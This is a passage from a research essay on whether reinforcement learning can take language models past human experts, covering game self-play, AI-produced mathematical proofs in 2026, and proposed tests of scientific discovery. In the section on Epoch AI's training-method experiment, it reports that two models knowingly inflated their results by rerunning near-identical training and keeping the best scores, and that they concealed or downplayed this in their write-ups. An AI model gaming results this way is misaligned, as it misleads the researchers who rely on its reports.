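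They argue that progress lasts only if the problems and the checking improve along with the solver, the model gets more capacity as it learns, and new information comes in from outside. *Dr. Zero* (2026) tries to bring in outside information by having one copy of a model write questions that another must answer with a search engine. Without such additions, self-play loops often stall within a few rounds. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in models that reward themselves by majority vote, which improve at first but suddenly collapse if training goes on too long.

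R-Zero was getting worse when training stopped, so more computation alone would not have helped. The other experiments were so small that it is hard to say where those systems would have stopped improving. SPIRAL, for example, used about 51,000 samples of play, while AlphaZero trained on 44 million games of chess.

### Language models that play chess

Hwang and colleagues studied RL on language models for chess in 2025. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, include this work among the attempts that reached only modest playing strength. Shen and colleagues' small models did improve steadily at chess puzzles with RL, but those models had first learned from human games instead of general text.

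Bhaskar and colleagues built Queen, a chess system that explains its moves in English, by connecting a small general language model to a network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine modeled on AlphaZero. They first trained the language model to read the chess network's internal activity by having it answer questions such as which pieces can give check. They then trained it to write explanations, using examples from GPT-5.6 Sol.

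Queen was rated 2697 on the scale used by the website Lichess, close to the median of 2730 for grandmasters. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2201, both below the median of 2470 for FIDE Masters, who rank below grandmasters. Each rating comes from only 32 games.

The rating without the chess network was 514, but the difference between 2697 and 514 exaggerates what the network contributed. The team removed the network only from Queen's first version, which scored 1782 with it. They also gave 514 to another model that lost all 32 of its games, so the number is better read as the bottom of the scale than as a measure of skill. A version that kept the chess network but was not trained to read it also scored 514.

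Seven rounds of a loop inspired by AlphaZero raised Queen from 1782 to 2697. In each position, Queen names three promising moves and analyzes the position after each one. A larger language model then combines the three analyses into one explanation. Looking ahead improves the explanation, and Queen learns to write the improved version directly from the original position.

However, Queen learns by imitating explanations that the chess engine Stockfish has helped to select, not from wins and losses. When all three of Queen's moves are mistakes, Stockfish supplies a better one, and the team discards explanations that lead to worse play. Both Stockfish and the chess network inside Queen already play better than Queen does. Queen therefore shows that a language model can learn the results of search from written explanations, but not that it can discover strong chess for itself.

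### What self-play still achieves in games

Programs built for a single game still make leaps through self-play. Stratego is a board game in which each player hides the identity of 40 pieces, so there are more than $10^{33}$ possible arrangements. Earlier attempts cost millions of dollars but did not surpass the best humans. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ataraxos, which learned from scratch for a few thousand dollars. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss.

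Ataraxos uses two networks to handle hidden pieces. One chooses moves, and the other, trained on the self-play games, predicts what the opponent's pieces might be. During play, the program draws several possible arrangements from these predictions, tries candidate moves in each, and adjusts its choice based on the results. Programs using the same techniques beat top players at a smaller version of Stratego and set new records in the cooperative card game Hanabi.

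Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, similarly used self-play to train a program for an online strategy game in which players see only part of the map. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the program beat the two strongest human players, one by 189 games to 67 and the other by 32 to 18.

Both teams had extremely fast simulators. The Stratego simulator processes millions of board changes per second, and the Generals.io simulator handles more than 40 million frames. A language model could use the same simulators but would gain little from their speed, because it takes so long to choose a move. Suppose it writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before each move and a chess game lasts 80 moves, counting both sides. Playing as many games as AlphaZero did would take about 3.5 trillion tokens, about 27 times as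 many as the run that solved a Millennium Prize problem used.

A laboratory could afford that but has little reason to, because chess engines are free and already beat everyone, and customers want models that write software. Nobody has seriously tried to make general models chess champions, so their low ratings are weak evidence about what RL can do for them. The success of Ataraxos is equally weak evidence for an AlphaZero-style leap in general models, because it shows only that self-play works well when the rules are exact, there is a clear winner, and a small network can play enormous numbers of games.

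None of these experiments took a general language model past the best humans at a game through self-play alone. A run that did so would show that a model first trained on human text can still reach superhuman play. The model might still improve little at other tasks, judging by SPIRAL, where playing games only slightly helped a model that already reasoned well.

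## How the mathematical results of 2026 measure up

Mathematics has the best verifiers outside games, so if RL can take language models past the best humans in any field, it should do so in mathematics first. Between May and November 2026, AI systems settled several hundred open questions, including the most famous one in mathematics. These results are the strongest evidence so far for an AlphaZero-style leap, but they support some parts of that idea much better than others.

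### From May to November

On May 20, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points in the plane. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reports that OpenAI announced ten more results on August 1, by an unreleased model called Astra. One was the first example of a non-sofic group. In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, the Fields medalist Timothy Gowers (2026) gathered from talks that whether such a group exists was one of the most important unsolved problems in group theory.

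In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven Millennium Prize Problems that each carry a $1 million reward. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a flow that starts smooth must stay smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a vortex that spirals inward and speeds up without limit in a finite time. About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, writing roughly 130 billion tokens. The vortex needs a smooth external force, and Aaronson points out in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that the proof does not resolve the case without one.

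On October 6, OpenAI released answers to 377 open questions in 722 papers, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*. Later that month it released a proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. Proving this is half of another Millennium problem. Douglas, Gross and colleagues accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026) but said that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work behind it.

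On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where the zeta function equals zero. The locations of these zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean and that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's.

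### The unit-distance problem

The unit-distance problem is to find the largest possible number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart among any $n$ points in the plane. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* gives an example with nine dots and a distance of one inch. Placing the dots in a straight line gives 8 pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12.

Erdős did better than a simple grid by shrinking it. On a grid with a spacing of 1/5, each point well inside the grid has 12 neighbors at a distance of exactly 1. Four of them lie five steps away along a row or column, and eight lie on diagonals, because $3^2 + 4^2 = 5^2$. A spacing of $1/\sqrt{65}$ gives 16 neighbors, as Understanding AI's *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths* explains. With the best choice of spacing, the number of pairs grows like

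$$n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$$

for some constant $C$. Since $\log\log n$ slowly grows without limit, the exponent sinks toward 1, and the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. The best upper limit that anyone has proved, about $n^{4/3}$, dates from 1984 and leaves a lot of room, but most experts thought he was right.

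OpenAI (2026) gave the problem to a new general-purpose reasoning model while testing it on a collection of Erdős's questions. The model proved Erdős wrong by showing that, for infinitely many $n$, there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, where $\delta$ is a fixed positive number.

The model's idea came from algebraic number theory. Each point of Erdős's grid corresponds to a Gaussian integer, a number of the form $a + bi$ with $i = \sqrt{-1}$, and two points are one unit apart when the difference between their rescaled numbers has size 1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with much larger number systems, which form grids in $f$ dimensions, where each dimension is itself a plane. It looked for numbers whose size is 1 in all $f$ dimensions. It then took every grid point inside a large box and kept only one of its $f$ coordinates, which flattens the arrangement into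 a single plane.

A simplified count shows why this helps. Suppose the box contains $A^f$ points and each has about $B^f$ neighbors at distance 1. Then $n = A^f$, and the number of pairs is about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}A^f B^f = \tfrac{1}{2}\,n^{1 + \log B/\log A}$$

The exponent doesn't depend on $f$, so it no longer falls toward 1 as $n$ grows. With the invented values $A = 1{,}000$ and $B = 1.1$, it is always 1.0138. In 100 dimensions, these values would give $10^{300}$ points with about 14,000 neighbors each.

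Erdős had in effect stayed in one dimension and searched for better spacings. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by nine mathematicians, describes letting the dimension grow as a new ingredient. The difficulty is keeping $A$ and $B$ steady while $f$ grows. To do this, the model used infinite class field towers, sequences of ever-larger number systems that number theorists have known about since the 1960s.

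The advantage appears only with enormous numbers of points. Understanding AI built a small arrangement of 1,345 points in a similar way and got 5,916 unit distances, while Erdős's method gives 7,632 with only 1,296 points. In the simplified proof by Alon and colleagues, the exponent exceeds 1 by about $6 \times 10^{-38}$. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin soon raised the exponent to 1.014114. *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (Senger, 2026) compares this figure with the upper limit, which remains 4/3.

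### How original the counterexample was

Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming" and had simply executed like an amazing mathematician. Arul Shankar, a number theorist and one of the nine, credited AI with more originality. OpenAI quotes him as writing that current models are "capable of having original ingenious ideas, and then carrying them out to fruition".

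They disagree less than it seems, because the model used existing ideas that nobody had successfully applied to this problem. Alon and colleagues trace the main steps to earlier work by several groups of number theorists. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, complained that the model had not credited very similar ideas in the literature, and said that a human who knew of them and failed to credit them would be guilty of professional malpractice.

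Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, explains in the companion paper why people had missed the construction. To find it, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture that Erdős repeatedly said was true, believe that other number systems were worth exploring, and know enough class field theory to finish. Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto had briefly considered a similar approach but dropped it because such attempts take a lot of time and often fail. Wood thinks that the nine would have found the counterexample themselves if they had spent as long looking for one as they did studying the model's.

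Gowers, also among the nine, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by how many hints an expert would need to find it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints is $k$ bits long and the expert then needs time $t$, the difficulty is roughly

$$2^k + t$$

because an expert without the hints could try all $2^k$ possibilities. Ten bits of hints mean about a thousand possibilities, and 40 bits mean about a trillion. For the unit-distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. On its face that is one bit, a choice between proving and disproving, but Gowers counts it as more because experts were so sure of the opposite. If they gave the conjecture a 5% chance of being false, for example, the hint would carry $-\log_2 0.05 \approx 4.3$ bits.

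Gowers guessed that the whole list of hints would be fairly short, and much shorter than the list for the best human work on a related problem, in which Larry Guth and Nets Katz brought unexpected tools into the field. His guess has some support. Soon after the announcement, Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan found that the publicly available GPT-5.5 also disproved the conjecture when given a small hint.

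Move 37's surprisal of about 13 bits was calculated from a policy trained only to imitate people, and nobody has published a comparable figure for the unit-distance idea. OpenAI did publish the model's success rate with different amounts of test-time compute. With the most compute, the model solved the problem about half the time, but this was after RL and long reasoning. The counterexample meets Karpathy's looser definition of Move 37, a discovery that surprises experts and turns out to be brilliant. Like many good moves in Go, it combined familiar parts in a direction that experts had dismissed.

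### Strength

Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved dozens of Erdős's problems, wrote that the AI had succeeded where "lots of excellent human researchers tried and failed". Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the subject's top journals, without hesitation. The later results on Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis were even stronger, as those problems had been open for about 90 and 167 years respectively.

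Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems for the October release and settled 377 of them, or about 9%. The average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About half of the results had already passed a check in Lean, which found no errors by the model but some in the existing literature.

In August, Gowers doubted that language models were better than all humans at every part of mathematics. He reasoned that models that work so fast would otherwise be producing far more results. A flood of results came two months later, which removes his reason for doubt but doesn't prove that the models are better at every part of mathematics.

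Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto changed his outlook even sooner. In May he said the model had been lucky to find a problem where experts had missed something, although he guessed such problems would turn out not to be rare. By September, in *A beginning for mathematics* (Litt, 2026), he took as a premise that systems "robustly superhuman at most or all aspects of mathematics" would be here soon.

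The case that language models are superhuman at solving problems already stated by others is therefore very strong, since no mathematician has ever answered hundreds of open questions in a few months.

### Counterexamples and proofs

It is harder to judge whether the systems also have deep new ideas. When Gowers first heard about the unit-distance result, he mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon no longer be needed. He was relieved to learn the next morning that the model had found a counterexample, because a computer might find one by trying many things and getting lucky, while a proof seemed to require a major new idea.

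By August, Gowers noted, almost all of the models' most famous results were counterexamples, though models could prove difficult statements too. He drew the distinction carefully, because logic alone doesn't settle what counts as a counterexample. In 1937, for example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every sufficiently large odd number is a sum of three primes. Formally, he showed that some number $N$ has the property that every odd number above it is such a sum. One could call $N$ a counterexample to the claim that no number has this property, but nobody would, because all the work went into proving the result for the odd numbers above $N$.

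OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result fits the pattern of finding a single exception, since it showed that smooth flow can break down. But October's results included proofs of general statements. They established a special case of the Hodge conjecture (another Millennium problem) and a new region where the zeta function has no zeros. The Riemann hypothesis is also a general statement, covering infinitely many zeros, so finding a single exception could not prove it.

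*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes at length Alpöge's note on the proof, which gives some idea of where the argument came from. Mathematicians had long ago proved a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. Sergei Stepanov's method for such problems is to construct a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution of an equation. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if each solution is a zero ten times over, there are at most 100 solutions.

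Taking derivatives detects when a polynomial vanishes several times over. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of such vanishing, and there is no ordinary way to differentiate them. Claude suggested getting the same effect from a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Studying the primes up to $X$ takes a chain of length $\sqrt{X}$, which would be a thousand lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge wrote that this one line would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

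That sounds much more like a major new idea than the unit-distance construction does, but it is the account of one participant, an employee of the company that makes Claude. In March, the prominent UCLA mathematician Terence Tao had said that a proof would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. If Tao was right, the proof contains one of these. Williams reported four days after the announcement that nobody could yet confirm this because the proof was long and still in a rough state.

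The judgments by Gowers and Bubeck quoted here all predate the Riemann proof, which weakens those that rested on counterexamples. The forecasts held up less well. In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* said the Riemann hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week before. Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters gave a 10% chance that anyone, including AI, would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, drew the same distinction as Gowers from the opposing position. He wrote that before November, one could still reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it.

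### Asking questions and opening fields

The philosopher Toby Ord raises a different objection in *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* (August 2026), and the Riemann proof barely affects it. Machines took over arithmetic in the 20th century and then much of algebra, and mathematicians moved on to more interesting work. Ord expects them to do so again when machines take over proof, because he considers asking the right questions and inventing new fields deeper than proving theorems.

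Nobody can find good questions by going through all the possible ones. A line of 60 characters drawn from 50 symbols can take about $10^{102}$ forms, and though most are nonsense, the meaningful ones are still far too many to list. Ord writes that a machine able to prove any true statement in a microsecond would not reach the unit-distance problem before the stars burned out. People somehow go almost directly to the questions that matter.

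Ord also tries to measure how much of the work lies in posing the question. A statement of 60 such characters contains up to 339 bits of information, and learning whether it is true adds one more, so by this measure the question supplies nearly all the information. But this measures the length of the statement, much as adding up the surprisal of every token in a proof mostly measures the proof's length. It also leaves out the work of finding the proof, which can be hard even when the question is short and familiar, as with the Riemann hypothesis, which fits on one line and which mathematicians had known for 167 years.

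His point about training is stronger. There is no good benchmark for asking questions, so there is no verifiable reward that RL could use. A model would have to pick up the skill from reading mathematics or as a side effect of learning to prove things. Ord found very little evidence either way about whether any model had done so.

A small piece of evidence appeared that same month. Anthropic had asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed but found a different new result about the zeta function, which Anthropic calls an "unintended byproduct". Many human research questions begin when someone notices a worthwhile result near the one they were seeking, though this is a long way from founding probability theory. Gowers had guessed in May that AI would soon become good at building theories, formulating definitions and asking interesting questions.

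Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium problem without those abilities, but this does not refute Ord's claim about mathematics. Patel agrees that inventing group theory matters far more than knowing how many unit distances $n$ points can have. However, Ord is asking for more than an AlphaZero-style leap, as is Hassabis with his example of inventing a game.

### Continued improvement and breadth

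The results improved quickly and soon cost far less. OpenAI executives put the cost of the Navier–Stokes proof in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), and Aaronson estimates at least $15 million. A month later, a newer OpenAI model needed only a nominal amount of computing for nearly all of its 377 answers, though those problems were mostly easier.

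The best evidence that training itself was responsible comes from the Navier–Stokes run. OpenAI had been training the model since August 28 and says the model's performance kept improving. Partway through the run, OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version. A comparison with AlphaGo Zero would require a curve of mathematical results against RL compute for a fixed base model, which OpenAI has not published.

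The October results cover nearly every branch of mathematics and come from a single model, whereas AlphaZero needed a separate network for each game. They are much weaker evidence about other fields. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything one can definitely test, including AI research. Williams thinks this could happen, but that models could also solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

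### What mathematicians have learned from the results

Within weeks, Bloom and three colleagues applied techniques related to the unit-distance idea to the sum-product conjecture, Quanta Magazine reports. The conjecture holds that adding and multiplying every pair of numbers in a large set must produce very many different sums or very many different products. The numbers from 1 to 10, for example, give only 19 different sums but 42 different products. The four mathematicians found sets of real numbers that produce fewer of both than expected. The version for whole numbers is still open.

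Bloom gave "a moderated yes" when he asked whether the counterexample had improved anyone's understanding of geometry. The counterexample showed that number theory has more to offer geometry than people suspected, but it brought no powerful new geometric tools.

The later results are harder to absorb. In September, Aaronson doubted that any human had yet read and understood the 166-page Navier–Stokes solution. Shortly before the October release, Tao warned that companies were harvesting solutions on a large scale in a way that leaves whole fields less fertile. Solving an open problem used to take years of work, which also produced new methods, trained students and raised further questions. Proofs produced in bulk can come without any of these benefits.

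The Riemann proof is the extreme case. Cutts (2026) calculates in *AI is turning math into a science* that just reading its 17 million lines would take more than 3,500 eight-hour days. Claude's draft in ordinary language ran to 250,000 pages, and Alpöge considered it "slop" and did not publish it. A year earlier, the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg had said that he would not count an enormous Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof, because proofs are meant to produce understanding.

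Alpöge predicted that others would greatly simplify the argument, perhaps at once. On November 25, five days after the announcement, a 76,000-line version appeared, which the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed by computer. Reading it at Cutts's speed would take 16 working days. The formal version of the unit-distance proof in *Beyond the Library* (2026) has 14,831 lines, though it assumes two earlier theorems without proving them. On December 1, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear Jack Thorne speak about the Riemann proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. They clearly want to learn from it, but it will take longer to find out whether it changes how they work, as AlphaGo changed how professionals play.

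### What produced the results

Unlike AlphaZero, the systems of 2026 had read most of what mathematicians have written. They could also think for a very long time, and in several cases they had expert help. Comparing the main results separates these causes a little:

| Result | What people contributed | What is known about its scale |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | Chose the question and helped to edit the write-up | One model, successful about half the time with the largest budget |
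| Navier–Stokes | Chose the problem, split up the approaches and passed on useful findings | 10,000 agents, 130 billion tokens, 88 hours |
| October release | Chose about 4,000 problems and edited one paper | About three hours of ChatGPT Pro for an average result |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge chose the line of attack | 17 million lines of Lean |

OpenAI has disclosed little about how it trained these models. It says the unit-distance model was not trained specifically for mathematics and had no special machinery for searching through proofs, unlike AlphaProof, which uses tree search. Its announcements of the unit-distance and Navier–Stokes results don't give the size of the base model, the amount of RL or the tasks used for RL. Nobody outside the company can run the base model on the same problems to see what RL added.

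RL almost certainly mattered, because it teaches a model to use a long chain of reasoning productively. For the same reason, the credit cannot be divided neatly between RL and test-time compute. Suppose a base model can make good use of 10,000 tokens and RL raises this to 10 million. A budget of millions of tokens would be wasted on the base model, but the trained model would need that budget to use its new ability.

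The unit-distance proof is the clearest example of the value of broad reading. Few people both cared about the problem and knew the necessary number theory, but the model had been trained on text about both. The Navier–Stokes agents could consult a stored copy of the internet, and Aaronson says everyone agrees that the solution built on an approach by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

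Large teams of agents helped with Navier–Stokes but are not essential, since one model produced the unit-distance proof in a single attempt. The agents that solved Navier–Stokes sent each other 2.7 million messages, or one for every 48,000 tokens they wrote, so they evidently did most of their thinking alone. Noam Brown told Patel that there is not yet good science on how well agents work together at this scale.

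Human guidance varied the most. OpenAI began its Navier–Stokes effort after hearing a rumor that two Millennium problems had fallen. Its staff told some groups of agents to look for a proof and others to look for a disproof, which gave the successful group the first hint on Gowers's list. After about 100 agents solved a related problem, the staff moved other agents onto Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also used an AI tool to collect the most useful findings from each group and pass them on.

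Even the rumor may have helped, since two young amateurs who used GPT-5.2 on Erdős's problems found that it made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they misled it into thinking the problem was easier. Scientific American reports that Buckmaster alleges OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning that he and Alpöge had used a particular method on a related problem, and that OpenAI denies this. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but it can't rule out that anonymized data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

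On the Riemann hypothesis, Alpöge combined two ideas from a simpler setting and steered Claude toward the right analogy, after which, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His contribution was large, but part of it may have come from AI, since his timeline of the proof begins with a result on Stepanov's method that OpenAI announced on October 6. The timeline ends less than six weeks later.

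## Observations that would favor each view

OpenAI and Anthropic could measure how much RL contributed to the proofs of 2026, because they have the base models. Other parts of the disagreement are harder to test, and some tests would take years, but each view leads to predictions that the others don't.

### Evidence that both sides expect

An observation favors a view only if it was more likely on that view than on the others. Suppose a believer in RL on language models gives a 95% chance that next year's models will score higher on math and coding benchmarks, and a skeptic gives 90%. If the scores rise, an undecided person's confidence in the believer's view should move only from 50% to 51%. Now suppose the believer gives a 30% chance that AI will run companies better than the best managers by a certain date, and the skeptic gives 3%. If that happens, the undecided person's confidence should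 move from 50% to 91%.

Higher scores in fields where answers can be checked are weak evidence, and so is a proof of another famous theorem after 2026, because skeptics who say that RL needs exact rewards expect both. Sutton also made an exception for mathematics. Another self-play champion at a game with a fast simulator wouldn't help decide between the views, and neither would another low chess rating for a general model.

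Scores are also becoming harder to interpret. In the METR paper *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they grow.

Few people have committed themselves to predictions as specific as those in this table, so most of them are inferences from their arguments.

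| Test | RL on language models is enough | Most tasks lack simulators and rewards | Language models are the wrong foundation | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same base model with and without RL | Trained model solves problems the base model never does | The same, but only where a checker exists | Base model nearly keeps up | No published result for a leading model |
| Old texts, later discovery | A large enough model succeeds | Fails unless it can test its theories | Fails if the theory needs new premises | Small models have mostly failed |
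| Slow or contested feedback | Superhuman results follow those in mathematics | Progress is no faster than the feedback | Only agents that learn from experience succeed | Nothing superhuman |
| New questions and theories | Appear as training broadens | Lag far behind answers | Stay rare and close to human ideas | A few small examples |
| Reasoning outside human language | Possible but unnecessary | Possible where rewards are exact | Stays close to human text | Some signs, hard to interpret |
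| Experts change their practice | In many fields | In checkable fields first | People use the answers, not the ideas | Early signs in mathematics |

### The same base model with and without RL

Researchers would choose several hundred open problems whose solutions Lean can check, then give a base model and its RL-trained version the same number of tokens for each problem. Each model should divide its tokens in whatever way suits it best, because base models make poor use of long answers. With 100 million tokens, the trained model might make ten attempts of 10 million tokens each, and the base model 10,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

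Suppose the trained model settles 45 of 500 problems, the same 9% as in OpenAI's October release. If the base model settled only 2, most of the success would be due to RL, but if it settled 40, RL would have added little to what repeated guessing and a proof checker can do. The pass@k studies found both patterns in much smaller models. Repeating the experiment with a tenth of the tokens would show whether the benefit of RL grows with thinking time.

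One confound is that the web now contains a lot of text by RL-trained models, so a recent base model may have learned to imitate some of their behavior. A base model trained only on text from before o1's release would avoid this problem. The result would also apply mainly to mathematics, because in most fields nobody could pick out one good attempt among 10,000.

No laboratory has published such a comparison for a leading model.

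### Rediscovering a theory from old texts

According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis proposed in February 2026 running the Einstein test by training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) similarly proposes judging AI by whether it can independently rediscover known breakthroughs.

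The views differ sharply on this test. Silver and Sutton think models inherit the mistakes of the people they imitate, so they should expect imitation alone to fail. In *LLMs can't jump*, Google DeepMind researcher Zahavy (2026) makes a stronger claim, which a single clean success would refute. He accepts that a language model could plausibly derive the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but he calls such models "structurally incapable" of coming up with the assumptions, because there was too little data to infer them from and nobody can deduce a premise.

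The test's difficulty depends on the cutoff date. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so Hassabis's model would start with much of the answer. A model limited to texts from before 1700, as Patel suggests, would have Newton's laws but no theory of electromagnetism and no geometry of curved space.

Several teams have trained models on old texts. The best known is talkie (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, *Introducing talkie*, 2026), which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, a small fraction of the data used to train current models.

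Results so far are poor. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, summarizes a *Nature* report on Machina Mirabilis, a model trained only on text from before 1900. Its developer gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the concept of light quanta. But it didn't develop the idea, and it mostly imitated the phrasing of old physics books.

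Even the one good answer is hard to score. The elevator is a large hint by Gowers's measure, and the reader noticed that the remark about pulses mattered only because they already knew about quanta. A fairer test would require the model to choose its best theory from its own attempts and name an experiment that would confirm it.

Later knowledge can also leak in. Talkie sometimes answers questions about the 1950s correctly, because archives misdate documents and digitization introduces errors. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) explains that talkie's developers read scanned pages with conventional text recognition because modern AI readers can insert present-day facts. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage with questions about 2,344 dated events. A model should know the events before its cutoff but not those after it. The check works only if the model remembers the earlier events,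 since a model that knew no history would also appear free of leaks.

Telling a current model to forget everything after 1911 would be much easier, but it doesn't reliably work. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) shows how much recognition can matter. Its experiment gave a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model pairs of competing theories, such as Einstein's relativity and Lorentz's ether, and asked which one was the reinterpretation. The model's accuracy was 87% with the real names and 48% when every name was replaced, about what guessing would give (50%). Relativity was the only case it still got right every time, because the formula $(1-v^2)^{-1/2}$ identifies the theory.

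ARIA (2026), a British government research agency, built a system called Albert that uses simulated instruments to explore invented worlds. These worlds have different physical laws from ours, so remembering real physics doesn't help. But an invented world is a simulator, so skeptics about rewards would also expect RL to do well there.

The failures so far are weak evidence against the laboratories' view, because the models are small and nobody has combined a past training cutoff with RL on the scale that the leading companies use. A success would be far more informative, if researchers could rule out leaks of later data.

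### Inventing a training method

The nearest existing test outside mathematics is in AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that applies the logic of a past-cutoff test to current models. The team chose a training technique published too recently for the models to have read about it, then checked whether the models could invent something as good.

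The human technique was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to devise a new technique, implement it, run the experiments and beat a strong baseline.

Sol's method at first appeared to achieve 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. After similar running times, it achieved only 15%. For example, if the baseline scored 50 points and SDPO scored 60, Sol's method would have scored 51.5. Even this gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Epoch AI put Fable 5 at 2% in its full report of October 7. Owen and Bye write only that Fable 5's technique failed to improve performance.

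Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs when their ideas didn't work and keeping the best scores. Their own reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Keeping the best score inflates results because training is noisy. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of five will on average score about 1.2 points too high, so a method that does nothing looks like an improvement. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

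The training data for newer models probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it but stopped after several bad results. The team also gave Fable 5 the paper. None of these attempts matched the original, so coming up with the idea was not the only obstacle.

This is a serious problem for Patel's forecast, because the models failed even though the reward was very clear. But Owen and Bye tested only one innovation. A published success is also a demanding standard, since most human projects don't produce anything as good as SDPO either. A fairer comparison would give several human researchers the same task and the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

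Agents do much better when each experiment is small and the goal is to improve a single number. In a contest described by Prime Intellect, they modify the training of a 124-million-parameter model so that it reaches a fixed accuracy at predicting text in as few steps as possible. They start from 3,290 steps, and the company compares their results with record claims, the latest of which is 2,600 steps. In other work on models of about this size, agents have beaten human experts.

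Kokotajlo told Patel he thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Epoch AI plans to repeat its experiment, and if Kokotajlo is right, models should soon match human techniques they haven't read about. If they keep failing while their benchmark scores rise, that will be strong evidence for the skeptics' view.

### Research questions from unpublished papers

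Epoch AI's models had a defined target to improve, whereas *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions with no single number to raise. These were the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference but not yet published, and an agent tried to answer each one without seeing the paper. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

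One question was how the personas that language models adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that predicts from tables starts receiving a different kind of data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and additional money for GPUs.

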